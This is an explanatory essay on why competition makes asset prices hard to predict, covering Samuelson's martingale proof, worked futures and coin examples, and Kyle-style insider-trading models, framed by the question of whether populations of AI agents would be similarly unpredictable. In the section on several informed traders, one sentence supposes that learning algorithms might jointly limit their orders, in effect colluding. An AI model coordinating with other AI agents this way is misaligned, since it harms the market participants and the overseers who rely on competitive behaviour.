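# How competition makes market prices hard to predict, and whether populations of AI agents would be too

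## What it means for a price to be unpredictable

In financial economics, the efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that the prices of traded assets, such as shares, bonds and wheat contracts, already reflect the information available about them. Where it holds, nobody can use that information to forecast price changes well enough to earn more than the normal reward for the risk of owning the asset. Economists developed the hypothesis in the 1960s, largely to explain puzzling statistical findings from previous decades.

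### The early findings

Louis Bachelier's 1900 doctoral thesis on speculation modeled the change in a price over any interval as a random draw from a bell curve. Earlier changes don't affect the draw, and the variance (the usual measure of spread) grows in proportion to the length of the interval. Physicists use the same mathematics for Brownian motion, the jitter of a particle suspended in a fluid. In *Brownian Motion in the Stock Market* (1959), Osborne derived the same kind of distribution for the logarithm of the ratio of a share's later price to its earlier price.

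For *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (1933), Alfred Cowles tested forecasters instead of prices, using the records of 45 professional agencies. Twenty fire insurance companies and 16 financial services picked individual shares, while 25 financial publications forecast the direction of the whole market. Some agencies belonged to more than one group. The 16 services made about 7,500 recommendations between January 1928 and July 1932, and their picks did worse than the average share by 1.43 percent a year, according to Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle*. Cowles answered the question in his title with "It is doubtful," as quoted in Bernstein's *Are Stock Prices Predictable?*

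Cowles's results were less clear-cut than later writers have suggested. Dimand and Veloce, in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, point out that a 1937 study by Cowles and Jones reported evidence against randomness in share prices, although economists now cite it as evidence for randomness. In 1944 Cowles also accepted that one unnamed forecaster had succeeded for too long for chance to explain it. When he judged the market forecasts of a *Wall Street Journal* editor, he compared rates of return without adjusting for risk, which later researchers considered a flaw.

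Prices themselves provided cleaner evidence. In *A Random-Difference Series for Use in the Analysis of Time Series* (1934, reprinted in Hendry and Morgan 1995), Holbrook Working observed that many economic series look like running totals of random numbers. The levels of such a series are far from random, since today's is close to yesterday's, but the changes between them are largely random. Working was thinking mainly of commodity prices, and he complained that economic theory had hardly begun to address the resemblance.

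A running total of random steps can seem to contain meaningful patterns. Burton Malkiel, an economist at Princeton, once had his students invent a share that started at fifty dollars and moved half a point up or down each day on the toss of a coin. He showed the chart to a chartist, a person who forecasts prices from patterns in past prices, and the chartist urged him to buy at once.

Maurice Kendall, a British statistician, found the same wandering in fifty years of Chicago wheat prices. He wrote in 1953 that it was "almost as if once a week the Demon of Chance drew a random number" and added it to the price (quoted in The Stone City, 2004). He expected economists to resist this conclusion, and he sympathized with them. If harvests, profits and wars drive prices, prices should show some trace of those causes, and a series with no pattern seems to come from a market with no logic. Such findings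 met with "horror and disbelief", according to a History of Economic Thought web page copied in the forum post *a summary of emh by economists*.

In the 1960s economists reversed this reading, arguing that price changes look random because so many people compete to predict them. Suppose wheat reliably rose every Friday. Traders who noticed would buy on Thursday, pushing up Thursday's price until Friday's rise was too small to be worth trading on. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, remark that the idea seems simple only in retrospect and took nearly a century to work out. Stein (1994), in *Price Discovery in Asset Markets*, traces one line of its development from a later paper by Working on futures prices (prices agreed now for delivery at a later date) to Paul Samuelson's 1965 proof that well-anticipated prices fluctuate randomly.

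### A price as a bet on future value

Buying a share is a bet on what it will be worth later. Suppose a company is awaiting a court ruling. Its shares will be worth $120 if it wins and $80 if it loses, and given what the public knows, the two outcomes are equally likely. The average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities, is $100. This is the conditional expectation of the share's value, meaning the average outcome given everything a forecaster knows when making the forecast. That knowledge is called the forecaster's information set. A court clerk who has read the draft ruling has a larger information set than the public, so the clerk's conditional expectation is either $120 or $80, depending on the ruling.

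When the share trades at $100, the public cannot predict whether it will rise or fall tomorrow, but the clerk can. Whether a price is predictable depends on what information the forecaster has, so the claim that a price "cannot be predicted" is incomplete unless it specifies that information.

If the price were $90, members of the public would gain by buying. If it were $110, they would gain by selling. Those who own no shares could sell short by borrowing a share, selling it at $110, and later buying one to return to the lender. The replacement would cost $100 on average, and they would keep the difference, but if it cost $120 they would lose money. Economists call this kind of trading arbitrage because it profits from a price that is too high or too low and, in doing so, pushes the price back. Strictly speaking, arbitrage carries no risk, as when someone buys wheat in one market and at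 the same time sells identical wheat for more in another.

Investors dislike risk, so they may refuse to pay $100 for a share that is equally likely to end up worth $80 or $120. If they will pay only $95, the share rises by $5 on average. That $5 is a risk premium, the extra average return that investors require for bearing a risk. The public can forecast the rise, but buyers don't bid the price up to eliminate it, because at any higher price they would think the reward too small for the chance of ending up with $80. Predictable changes of this sort are therefore compatible with fierce competition.

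### Independent changes, random walks and martingales

Three different statements go under the name of randomness in prices, and much confusion comes from swapping one for another.

- Price changes are independent if the odds of each change are the same whatever changes came before it. Fama (1965), in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, writes this as Pr(x(t) = x | x(t−1), x(t−2), …) = Pr(x(t) = x), where x(t) is the change in period t and the bar means "given". Example: a fair coin sends the price up or down each day, by $5 on the first Monday of the month and by $1 on every other day.
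- A price follows a random walk if its changes are independent and also all come from one and the same probability distribution. Example: a fair coin sends the price up or down by $1 every day, first Mondays included.
- A price is a martingale if its expected next value, given the information set, equals its present value. Example: a fair coin sends the price up or down each day, by $5 after three rises in a row and by $1 otherwise.

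In the last example, anyone who has seen three rises in a row knows that a large move comes next, but not its direction. The average change is therefore zero, and a bet on a rise or a fall gains nothing on average. Chadha (2016), in *The Efficient Markets Hypothesis*, gives the formula as E[p(t+1) | Ω(t)] = p(t), where p is the price, E the expectation and Ω(t) the information set, which must contain at least the present price and all past ones.

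Independence also doesn't guarantee that the average change is zero. Suppose the price rises $1 on heads and falls $1 on tails, and the coin comes up heads 60 percent of the time. Each toss is independent of the last, but the price still gains 20 cents a day on average. Economists call this average change drift. In Chadha's notation, slightly simplified, a random walk with drift is s(t) = s(t−1) + a + ε(t), where a is the drift and ε(t) is the random part. The best forecast k periods ahead is s(t) + a·k, so with the loaded coin, the forecast for ten days ahead is today's price plus $2. A risk premium produces the same kind of drift, so economists usually take out the normal return before applying the martingale idea to prices.

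Fama based his theory on the random walk, while Samuelson used the martingale. In *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Delcey recounts Samuelson's objection that a random walk has no special connection with competition. A monopolist who sells at a fixed price may face demand that is the sum of many small independent influences. The quantity sold may then behave much like a random walk, even though no rival trader has anticipated anything. Competition to forecast prices affects the expected price change, which is what a martingale describes.

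Share prices do not literally follow a random walk. If they did, their returns would be uncorrelated, and the variance of a four-week return would be four times that of a one-week return. *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks* (Lo and MacKinlay, 1987) found that weekly American returns from 1962 to 1985 broke this rule. Small companies' shares accounted for most of the discrepancy, but neither infrequent trading nor changes in volatility (how widely prices swing) could explain it. Ruling out volatility matters because volatility that depends on the past would contradict the random walk but not the martingale. In these data, past returns carried some information about the average of later ones.

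A pattern in past prices can be statistically real but useless to a trader. Fama had already given the example of a share that rises by a tiny amount one day and falls by the same amount the next, forever. Its price changes are perfectly dependent, but a trader can't profit from them if each move is one cent and buying and selling the share costs five cents in total. Fama didn't expect any real price series to be perfectly independent. He proposed that the random walk is good enough for a trader as long as the trader can't use past prices to earn more than by buying and holding.

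### How traders neutralize patterns

Fama also explained in words why competition should remove the patterns worth trading on. He assumed that each share has an intrinsic value, which depends on the company's earnings prospects and which nobody knows exactly. He called disagreement about this value noise. He found the alternative, that prices are accumulated whim unconnected with economic events, unappealing because too many investors work painstakingly to estimate what companies are worth.

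Fama credits Bachelier and Osborne with the simplest explanation of independent price changes, which is that news arrives independently and noise follows no consistent pattern. He thought these assumptions were extreme. Opinion leaders can sway other investors, so that one error leads to similar errors, and good news may tend to follow good news. Either tendency would by itself create patterns in prices.

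He replied by adding many sophisticated traders of two types. Some are better than others at predicting news and judging how it affects intrinsic value, and some are better at the statistics of price charts. If one enthusiast attracts another and a share begins to climb above its intrinsic value, the value analysts expect it to fall back, so they sell it or sell it short. The chart readers may have only a vague idea of the intrinsic value, but they have seen such climbs before, so they sell too. With enough of these traders, the bubble bursts early or never forms.

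The same reasoning applies to news. If one piece of good news makes another likely, traders who understand this bid the price up for both when the first arrives. If prices usually move only part of the way to the new value when news breaks, traders learn to buy right after good news and sell right after bad, which removes the lag. Prices will still miss the new value, because nobody can measure it exactly, but they should overshoot as often as they fall short.

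The argument implies that once chart readers have removed the patterns in prices by trading on them, chart reading earns nothing. Value analysts keep their advantage because a changing economy keeps producing news, and those who judge it best will usually make larger profits than those who judge it badly.

Fama argued that all this can happen. It requires many sophisticated traders with enough money to move the price. They must also believe that prices tend back towards intrinsic value, or they would have no reason to sell into a bubble. Such traders have a motive to remove patterns they can profit from, such as a predictable rise, but Fama's argument gives them no motive to remove a pattern in which three rises are followed by a $5 move that is equally likely to be up or down. His mechanism therefore leads more naturally to a martingale than to the fully independent changes he was defending.

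### Three information sets

In a 1970 review, Fama defined an efficient market as one whose prices always "fully reflect" available information. A research note from University College London, excerpted by Evidence Investor, explains this with a thought experiment. A market is efficient with respect to a set of information if revealing that information to every participant would not move the price. According to the note, "fully" is so demanding, taken strictly, that the hypothesis is almost certainly false. In practice, economists argue about how close a given market comes to this standard, and for which information.

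Fama's review sorted the evidence on market efficiency by the kind of information tested. Weak-form efficiency means that nobody can gain from past prices, such as the chart of the company's shares in the court case. Semi-strong efficiency extends this to all other public information, such as the filings, the judge's earlier rulings and the company's accounts. Strong-form efficiency adds private information, so even the clerk with the draft ruling could not profit, because the price would already be $120 or $80. A market that meets one standard also meets any weaker one. Every test needs a model of the normal reward for risk, and a wrong model can make an efficient market look inefficient or the reverse.

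Financial markets are the best-studied population of capable optimizers, with long price records and large rewards for accurate forecasts. AI agents may come to form another such population. An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and today its core is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text. People who want to know how large groups of these agents will behave might take markets as a precedent, because traders are capable and respond to one another, and the prices they jointly produce are very hard to forecast. Would a population of capable AI agents also be collectively hard to forecast, or does the unpredictability of prices depend on something particular to trading?

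## Samuelson's proof that well-anticipated prices cannot be forecast

Fama explained in words why competition should remove profitable patterns. Paul Samuelson, an economist at MIT, proved a narrower claim. He showed that if a price always equals the best available estimate of what a contract will be worth when it ends, then the average change in that price, given the information behind the estimate, is zero.

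Samuelson published the proof in 1965 in the *Industrial Management Review*, an MIT business school journal that he later called "very obscure". His former assistant Robert Merton recalls in *Samuelson Interview* (Merton, 2018) that Samuelson had by then been giving seminars on the subject for nearly a decade. Delcey reports that Samuelson hesitated to publish the result because it was so simple.

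### The proof, line by line

A commodity such as wheat has both a futures price and a spot price, which is the price for immediate delivery. S(t) is the spot price at date t, and F(t) is the price at date t of a futures contract for delivery at date T.

On the delivery date the futures price must equal the spot price, so F(T) = S(T). If the futures price were $203 a tonne and the spot price $200, a trader could buy wheat, sell a futures contract, deliver the wheat and keep $3 a tonne. Economists usually justify the equality with this arbitrage argument. Aïd, Campi and Lautier (2015), in *On the spot-futures no-arbitrage relations in commodity markets*, instead derive the relation between the two prices from the decisions of a single firm that produces and stores the commodity and trades the futures contract to maximize its expected profit. In their model too, the futures price is an expectation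 of the spot price at delivery, but calculated with risk-adjusted probabilities.

Nobody knows S(T) before the delivery date, so any profit is uncertain and strict arbitrage can't determine the futures price. Samuelson instead assumed, as an axiom, that traders know the probability of every possible spot price at delivery and that their bids bring the futures price to the probability-weighted average of those prices. The proof takes five lines, with Ω(t) again standing for the information set at date t.

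1. Today's futures price is today's expectation of the spot price at delivery: F(t) = E[S(T) | Ω(t)].
2. Tomorrow traders will apply the same rule to tomorrow's information: F(t+1) = E[S(T) | Ω(t+1)].
3. Today nobody has tomorrow's information, so tomorrow's futures price is uncertain. Its expected value today is E[F(t+1) | Ω(t)] = E[ E[S(T) | Ω(t+1)] | Ω(t) ], an expectation of an expectation.
4. The law of iterated expectations reduces the right-hand side to a single expectation, E[S(T) | Ω(t)].
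5. By line 1, that is F(t). Therefore E[F(t+1) | Ω(t)] = F(t), and the expected change in the futures price is zero.

The key step is line 4, which uses the law of iterated expectations. This law is a general fact about probability. The average of the estimates a person might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is, equals the estimate the person holds today. For example, the share from the court case will be worth $120 if the company wins and $80 if it loses. If a preliminary hearing tomorrow goes well, the chance of winning will rise to 70 percent and the share's expected value will be $108. If the hearing goes badly, the chance will fall to 30 percent and the expected value will be $92. When these two outcomes are equally likely, the average of the two values is $100, which is also the expected value before the hearing.

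The law's one condition is that tomorrow's information set contains everything in today's. If traders forgot things overnight, their estimates could drift in ways that someone with a better memory could forecast.

Past changes in the futures price are part of Ω(t), so the expected next change is zero whatever they were. Successive changes are therefore uncorrelated, though they need not be independent. Repeating the argument one period at a time shows that the best forecast of the futures price at any date up to delivery is the current futures price. Samuelson could call this a "fairly sweeping theorem" in the abstract of *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (Samuelson, 1965; 2015 reprint) because he placed very few restrictions on how the spot price behaves. Even if the spot price follows seasons or cycles, the expected change in the futures price is still zero, because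 traders who know about those patterns have already allowed for them in line 1.

### A predictable spot price with an unpredictable futures price

Commodity prices often return to a normal level. A bad harvest makes wheat expensive, farmers plant more, and the price comes back down. In the interview with Merton, Samuelson described one of his earlier papers, about a crop that is exposed to random weather and stored between seasons. In that paper, the probabilities of different prices settle into a stable pattern. He said he had never believed in a true random walk, under which a pea would eventually sell for as much as a Cadillac.

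Suppose the normal price of wheat is $200 a tonne, and any deviation from it halves each period on average. If d(t) is the deviation at date t, then d(t+1) = ½·d(t) + ε(t+1), where ε is a surprise that averages zero. The spot price today is $208, so the deviation is $8. Anyone who knows the rule can forecast that the spot price will fall by $4, $2 and $1 over the next three periods.

A futures contract for delivery in three periods costs $201 today, because the deviation should shrink from $8 to $4, then to $2, then to $1. If it is $4 next period, as expected, two more halvings should still bring it to $1, so the futures price stays at $201. The spot price has fallen by $4, as everyone forecast, and the holder of the futures contract has neither gained nor lost.

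Only a surprise moves the futures price. If the deviation next period is 6 instead of the expected 4, two halvings will bring it to 1.5, and the futures price rises to $201.50. If it is 2, the futures price falls to $200.50. Upward and downward surprises cancel on average, so the expected change in the futures price is zero even though the spot price is highly predictable.

With n periods left to delivery, the futures deviation is the spot deviation divided by 2 to the power n. Surprises are divided by the same factor, so a surprise of a given size moves the futures price more as delivery approaches.

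| Periods left to delivery | Spot deviation if there are no surprises | Futures deviation if there are no surprises | Futures move after a $2 surprise in the spot price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | $0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | $0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | $1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $2.00 |

Ten periods before delivery, the same $2 surprise would move the futures price by about a fifth of a cent, because nearly all of the disturbance should have faded by the time the wheat changes hands. Economists call this rise in volatility towards delivery the Samuelson effect. It breaks the random walk but leaves the martingale intact. A trader with a calendar can forecast that the futures price will swing more widely next period, but not which way it will go. (Volatility in real markets is forecastable for other reasons as well.)

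The forecast fall in the spot price is hard to exploit. People who own spare wheat can sell it at $208, and many will. Anyone else would have to borrow wheat, sell it and return it later, and owners charge for lending wheat when it is scarce. Millers who need grain this week can't wait for next month's lower price. Merchants may also keep a little wheat when they expect the price to fall, because having some at hand is convenient. Samuelson recalled in the interview that economists already believed this, but he had failed to derive it in his model. A forecast rise is easier to trade on, since anyone with a warehouse can buy wheat now and sell it later. Their buying should hold the expected rise down to roughly the cost of storage and interest.

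### Required returns and shares

Samuelson's second version of the theorem replaces the expected gain of zero with a constant percentage gain. Suppose investors will hold the contract only if they expect a return of r per period. They will then pay less than the expected spot price, with a larger discount the further away delivery is:

F(t) = E[S(T) | Ω(t)] / (1+r)^(T−t).

The next period's price is discounted over one period fewer, so E[F(t+1) | Ω(t)] = (1+r)·F(t). If the expected spot price at delivery is $242, r is 10 percent and delivery is two periods away, the price today is $200 and the expected price next period is $220. Everyone can forecast the rise, but it gives holders only the return they require. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and dividing each price by (1+r)^t turns the series back into a martingale. This depends on r being constant. If investors' dislike of risk led them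 to require a higher return in some periods than in others, price changes would become partly forecastable even if no one had made a mistake.

A share has no delivery date, but it gives its owner a series of dividends, each of which resembles a futures contract with its own date. Samuelson (1973), in *Proof That Properly Discounted Present Values of Assets Vibrate Randomly*, assumed that the price of a share equals the sum of its expected future dividends, each discounted for the time until the company pays it:

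P(t) = E[D(t+1) | Ω(t)]/(1+r) + E[D(t+2) | Ω(t)]/(1+r)² + …

Here P is the price of the share and D the dividend. By the 1965 theorem, each term grows at the rate r on average until its dividend arrives. The sum must therefore do the same, once the dividend just received is counted as part of the investor's return:

E[P(t+1) + D(t+1) | Ω(t)] = (1+r)·P(t).

For example, a company might be expected to pay $110 a share next year and $121 the year after, and then close with nothing left. At a required return of 10 percent, each dividend is worth $100 today, so the share costs $200. Next year the owner expects to receive $110 and still hold a share worth $110, the value by then of the last dividend. The total of $220 gives the required 10 percent return, even though the share's price should fall from $200 to $110. Short sellers can't profit from this predictable fall, because they must pay the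 $110 dividend to whoever lent them the share.

Dividends may follow a business cycle that keeps returning to normal, much as the price of wheat does. Samuelson wrote that even then, intelligent speculation can "whiten" share-price changes, turning them into white noise, in which earlier values don't help forecast later ones. He called a series red noise if rises tend to precede falls, and blue noise if rises tend to precede more rises, though other fields use the colors differently. Dividends can therefore be red or blue while the returns on the share are white.

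Under the 1973 theorem, investors with better information or better methods of analysis can still earn above-average gains, as the court clerk could. The theorem also rests on a stricter assumption than Fama's. Delcey points out that Samuelson's share price equals the expected value of the dividends at every moment, while Fama's equals intrinsic value only on average. Later researchers disputed that equality, and LeRoy (1990), in *Capital Market Efficiency*, reports that share prices have been more volatile than they would be in an efficient market.

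### Nine heads in a row

In the wheat example a rise and a fall could be equally likely, but a martingale doesn't require this, as a coin can show. In *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, Yudkowsky (2009) joked about how a coin that had landed heads many times would behave if physical objects were like market prices. Some readers took him literally, and one concluded that the chance of heads on the next flip really would return to 50 percent because all the traders are trying to outguess one another.

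Another commenter, "behemoth", replied that traders' beliefs can't alter the bias of a coin. They can alter the price of a contract on the coin, and he cited Samuelson's theorem for that price. He calculated the contract's fair price and noted that its expected change is zero even though it need not rise half the time. The full calculation shows that the odds of a rise can be far from even.

Suppose nobody knows the coin's chance of heads, p, and before the first flip every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of n heads in a row is then the average of pⁿ over those values, which is 1/(n+1). Nine heads in a row have probability 1/10, and ten have probability 1/11. Someone who has seen nine heads in a row should therefore put the chance of a tenth at (1/11) ÷ (1/10) = 10/11. More generally, after h heads in n flips, the chance of heads on any later flip is (h+1)/(n+2).

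Now suppose traders can buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the eleventh flip is heads. After nine flips, all heads, it costs 10/11 of a dollar, or about 90.9 cents. The tenth flip can then come up heads or tails.

- Heads, with probability 10/11, makes the record ten heads in ten flips and raises the price to 11/12, about 91.7 cents.
- Tails, with probability 1/11, makes the record nine heads in ten flips and lowers the price to 10/12, about 83.3 cents.

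The expected price after the tenth flip is (10/11)·(11/12) + (1/11)·(10/12) = 120/132 = 10/11, the same as the price before the flip. Heads raises the price by 1/132 of a dollar, about three quarters of a cent, and tails lowers it by 10/132, about seven and a half cents. The loss is ten times as large as the gain but one-tenth as likely, so the two cancel on average.

A forecaster who predicted that the price would rise would be right about 91 percent of the time but, on average, would earn nothing by buying the contract. The next flip and the probable direction of the price are both predictable, even though predicting them yields no expected profit. A long record of correctly predicting the direction is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can make money, unless the record also includes the sizes of the gains and losses.

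### One careful believer is enough

The coin calculation would be the same without a market. Suppose one person flips the coin alone, estimates the probability that the eleventh flip will be heads, and revises the estimate after each flip using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. After nine heads the estimate is 10/11, and after the tenth flip it is 11/12 if the coin lands heads or 10/12 if it lands tails. These estimates form a martingale for the same reason that the prices do.

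Line 4 of Samuelson's proof applies to the estimates of anyone who updates consistently. A doctor might put the chance of an infection at 30 percent before a blood test and at 80 or 5 percent afterwards, but the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely the doctor thinks each one is, must be 30 percent. If the doctor expected that average to be 40 percent, the first estimate should have been 40 percent.

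Samuelson complained that the random walk has no special connection with competition, and this complaint is also relevant to his own theorem. Competition enters only in line 1, as a reason to believe that the futures price equals the expected spot price. The rest of the proof requires only consistent beliefs, so it holds for one trader as well as for a million. The theorem alone is therefore not evidence that a crowd of capable people must be hard to forecast.

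The result also depends on whose probabilities are used. Suppose the coin is fair despite the nine heads, and one observer knows this because she made it. She gives the tenth flip an even chance of heads, so she expects the price after it to be ½·(11/12) + ½·(10/12) = 87.5 cents. The traders are paying 90.9 cents and expect no change, but she expects a fall of 3.4 cents and would sell. The traders updated correctly from a reasonable starting view that doesn't match the coin, so their prices are a martingale by their own probabilities but not by hers. Samuelson excluded such cases by assuming that traders know the true probabilities, and in 1973 he allowed dividends to follow any random process provided that it was "known".

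### What Samuelson left open

Samuelson openly assumed that traders anticipate well. He wrote that "it is tempting to assume" that people in the market make as full use of the probabilities as they can (quoted by Delcey). He also warned that "From a nonempirical base of axioms, you never get empirical results" (quoted by Merton in *On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis*, 1985). Because his theorem takes good anticipation as a premise, finding out whether real traders anticipate well requires evidence from markets.

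At the end of the paper, Samuelson added that he had not proved that actual competitive markets work well, or that speculation or random price changes would be good. Nor had he proved that someone who makes money by speculating deserves it or has done anyone else any good. He left open whether market prices lead people to a set of beliefs that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could benefit one person without harming another. Marginal Revolution's *Paul Samuelson’s proof that properly anticipated prices fluctuate randomly* singles out these caveats, including those on what the probability distributions might mean, as still worth reading.

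Well-anticipated prices are martingales, but the converse doesn't hold, because a price that looks like a martingale may still be a poor estimate of value. Merton therefore treats the martingale property as necessary for rational prices but not sufficient. Delivery partly protects futures contracts from this problem. If a futures price is a martingale given some information, and equals the spot price at delivery, then working backwards from delivery shows that every earlier futures price was the expected spot price at delivery given that information. Shares, by contrast, have no date on which their price must equal their value.

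Suppose a share costs 20 percent more than it is worth, and the error shrinks by a fiftieth of its size each month. The correction lowers the share's return by about a third of a percentage point a month, which is hard to see when the price often moves by several percent. Summers (1986), in *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?*, showed that valuations can be very wrong for a long time without statistical tests of returns detecting it. He added that speculators would find such errors as hard to detect as economists do, so they can't be relied on to correct them.

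Holbrook Working had raised a similar doubt in a letter to Samuelson in 1961. The best tests he knew had found no significant departure from randomness in price movements, but he could not believe that actual markets were perfect, so he blamed the tests. According to Delcey, Samuelson continued to regard the price of any individual asset as close to a martingale, but came to think that prices across the market as a whole could move far from fundamental value.

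Economists later built much larger theories on rational expectations, the assumption that people's expectations match the true probabilities. In the interview with Merton, Samuelson refused to support the version of this idea that credits the public with a "wisdom of the crowds" about the whole economy. He accepted the more modest claim that people learn not to fall for the same trick again and again.

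Lucas (1978), in *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy*, built a theory of share prices on rational expectations, but he too qualified the assumption. He regarded it as a likely property of the outcome once some unspecified process of learning and adjustment has finished, not as a description of how people think or learn. He acknowledged that economists still lacked a theory of stability, which would explain what forces push an economy towards such expectations and why it stays there.

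## How competing traders move information into prices

Samuelson's first line assumes that traders' bids bring a price to its expected value. In the 1980s economists built models of how trading could do this. In these models, some people know more than others, everyone with information tries to profit from it, and the price moves because an order to buy or sell is evidence about value.

In the earlier example, a company's shares will be worth $120 or $80 after a court ruling, and the public considers the two outcomes equally likely. Customers come one at a time to trade a single share with a market maker, a trader who sets prices and stands ready to buy or sell at them. One customer in five has read the draft ruling. The rest are noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to information about value, such as needing cash, and are as likely to buy as to sell.

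If the company is going to win, the fifth of customers who have read the ruling and half of the others will want to buy, which makes 60 percent. If it is going to lose, only 40 percent will. A request to buy therefore raises the chance of a win from 50 to 60 percent, and the share's expected value from $100 to $104. A market maker who sold for less would lose money on average, and one who asked for more would lose the customer to a rival, so the price is $104. By the same reasoning, a customer who wants to sell gets $96.

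After one purchase at $104, a second would be at $107.69, while a sale would bring the price back to $100. The market maker puts the chance of another purchase at 52 percent, so it expects an average price of 0.52 × $107.69 + 0.48 × $100 = $104, which is no change. A customer who has read that the company will win puts that chance at 60 percent and expects an average price of $104.62. The price is therefore a martingale given the market maker's information, but not given this customer's.

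Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, describes the model behind this example, which Glosten and Milgrom published in 1985. He points out that informed traders in the model don't simply copy other traders. If they all ignored their private information, market makers would learn nothing from their orders and the price wouldn't move, so anyone who did use private information would profit. Herding can occur in more complicated versions, for instance when traders are unsure how good other people's information is.

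### One informed trader

Customers in that example can't choose how much to trade. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) lets a single informed trader, the insider, choose. The share's value v follows a bell curve with average p₀ and variance σv². The insider knows v and orders x shares, with a negative number meaning a sale. Noise traders together order u shares, where u is independent of v and follows a bell curve with average zero and variance σu².

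Market makers see only the total order flow, y = x + u. They compete for it until the price equals the share's expected value given y, so they make no profit on average. Two competing market makers are enough to produce this result if both are risk-neutral.

1. Suppose market makers set the price by the rule p = p₀ + λy. The number λ is the price impact, the amount by which each extra share ordered moves the price.
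2. The insider expects noise traders' orders to cancel out, so an order of x shares should bring a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)·x. This is largest when x = β(v − p₀), with β = 1/(2λ).
3. Market makers can work out the insider's rule, so they know that y = β(v − p₀) + u. For quantities that follow bell curves, the best estimate of v is a straight-line function of y with slope Cov(v, y)/Var(y), where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. Hence λ = βσv² / (β²σv² + σu²).
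4. Combining steps 2 and 3 gives β = σu/σv and λ = σv/(2σu).

Kyle proved that this is the only equilibrium in which both sides use linear rules. After market makers see the order flow, the remaining variance of v is σv²(1 − λβ). Since λβ = ½, one round of trading removes exactly half of the variance.

Suppose the share is worth $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $10, and noise traders' total order has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Price impact is then half a cent for each share ordered. An insider who knows the share is worth $110 orders 1,000 shares, expects to pay $105 each, and expects a profit of $5,000. Ordering 2,000 shares would push the expected price to $110 and leave no expected profit, while ordering 500 would give an expected profit of only $3,750.

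The insider's profit comes from noise traders, whose average loss is also $5,000. They tend to buy at prices that their own orders have raised and sell at prices that their own orders have lowered. More noise trading doesn't make the price less informative in this model. If noise traders double their orders, the insider can hide a larger order among them and doubles it too, so market makers learn as much as before.

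### Several traders with the same information

Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov (2017), in *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments*, solved the one-round model for any number of traders and almost any pattern of information. When N traders all know v, the solution is short. If each of the others orders β(v − p₀), one trader's expected profit from ordering x shares is

[v − p₀ − λ(N − 1)β(v − p₀) − λx]·x.

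The best choice of x must again equal β(v − p₀), since all the traders are in the same position, and this gives λβ = 1/(N + 1). The market makers' formula becomes λ = Nβσv² / (N²β²σv² + σu²). Together they give

β = σu/(σv√N) and λ = [√N/(N + 1)]·(σv/σu).

The share of the variance not reflected in the price is 1 − Nλβ = 1/(N + 1), and the traders' expected joint profit is [√N/(N + 1)]·σvσu. The numbers from the example give the following results.

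| Informed traders | Variance left unrevealed | Expected price of a share worth $110 | Expected joint profit | Expected profit of each trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $105.00 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | 20% | $108.00 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 9 | 10% | $109.00 | $3,000 | $333 |
| 99 | 1% | $109.90 | $995 | $10 |

Four traders acting as one would order 1,000 shares in total and split a profit of $5,000, but acting separately they order 2,000 shares and split only $4,000. Each trader's order raises the price the other three pay, but each considers only the effect on their own purchase, so they trade more than is best for the group. The result therefore depends on traders not jointly limiting their orders, which we can't assume when learning algorithms do the trading.

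In the model, competition among market makers sets the price equal to the share's expected value given the order flow. *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders* (Choi and Larsen, 2026) attributes to this competition the fact that the price is a martingale for anyone who knows only the order flow, whether there is one informed trader or 99. Competition among informed traders reduces the further price change that they themselves can predict. A lone insider who knows that the share is worth $110 expects the price to rise another $5 once the news is public, while each of 99 insiders expects it to rise another ten cents.

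A statistical test on past prices could therefore find no pattern in either market, however much the best-informed traders can forecast.

### Trading over many rounds

With more than one round, a lone insider has a reason to be patient, because a large early order reveals information that could earn money later. Kyle showed that as trading becomes continuous, the insider's information enters the price at a constant rate and is fully included by the close. The insider then earns twice as much on average as in a single round.

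If the share starts the day at $100 and is worth $110, the insider expects a price of $102.50 a quarter of the way through and $105 at the halfway point. Market makers, who see the same prices and the same total orders, expect no change at any moment. Noise traders cause most of the moment-to-moment movement, but their orders push the price in both directions while the insider's keep pushing it toward $110, so the insider determines where the price ends up.

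When a second insider has the same information, neither can gain by trading slowly any longer, because the other would trade on it first. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that competing insiders reveal most of their shared information very quickly. As the time between trading rounds approaches zero, they reveal all of it immediately. Vives adds that risk-averse insiders trade even faster, because waiting exposes them to uncertain future prices.

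Insiders also trade differently when they must disclose their trades. Vives describes a 2001 model by Huddart, Hughes and Levine in which a lone insider must report each trade before the next round. An order based only on the share's value would reveal that value in the first report, so the insider adds a random number of shares to every order except the last. This noise makes up half of the variance of the next-to-last order and a larger fraction for earlier orders. With three rounds, for example, it makes up two thirds of the variance of the first order. Even so, market makers learn the share's value faster than they would without disclosure, and the insider earns less in every round.

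### When traders know different things

Competing insiders trade less aggressively when each holds a different piece of the information. Foster and Viswanathan (1996) modeled traders who each receive a private signal, which may be closely or loosely related to the others' signals. Vives reports that in their simulations, prices revealed less when the signals had less in common. Rivals would have learned more from an aggressive order than market makers would, because rivals could combine it with their own signals. Each trader therefore held back and waited for the others to reveal information.

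Traders wait more as trading goes on. Suppose a share's value is the sum of two parts, and each of two traders knows a different part. Late in the day, market makers can estimate the sum well but not each part. If one part is larger than they think, the other is probably smaller, so one trader wants to buy while the other wants to sell. Their orders largely cancel out, and market makers see only the total.

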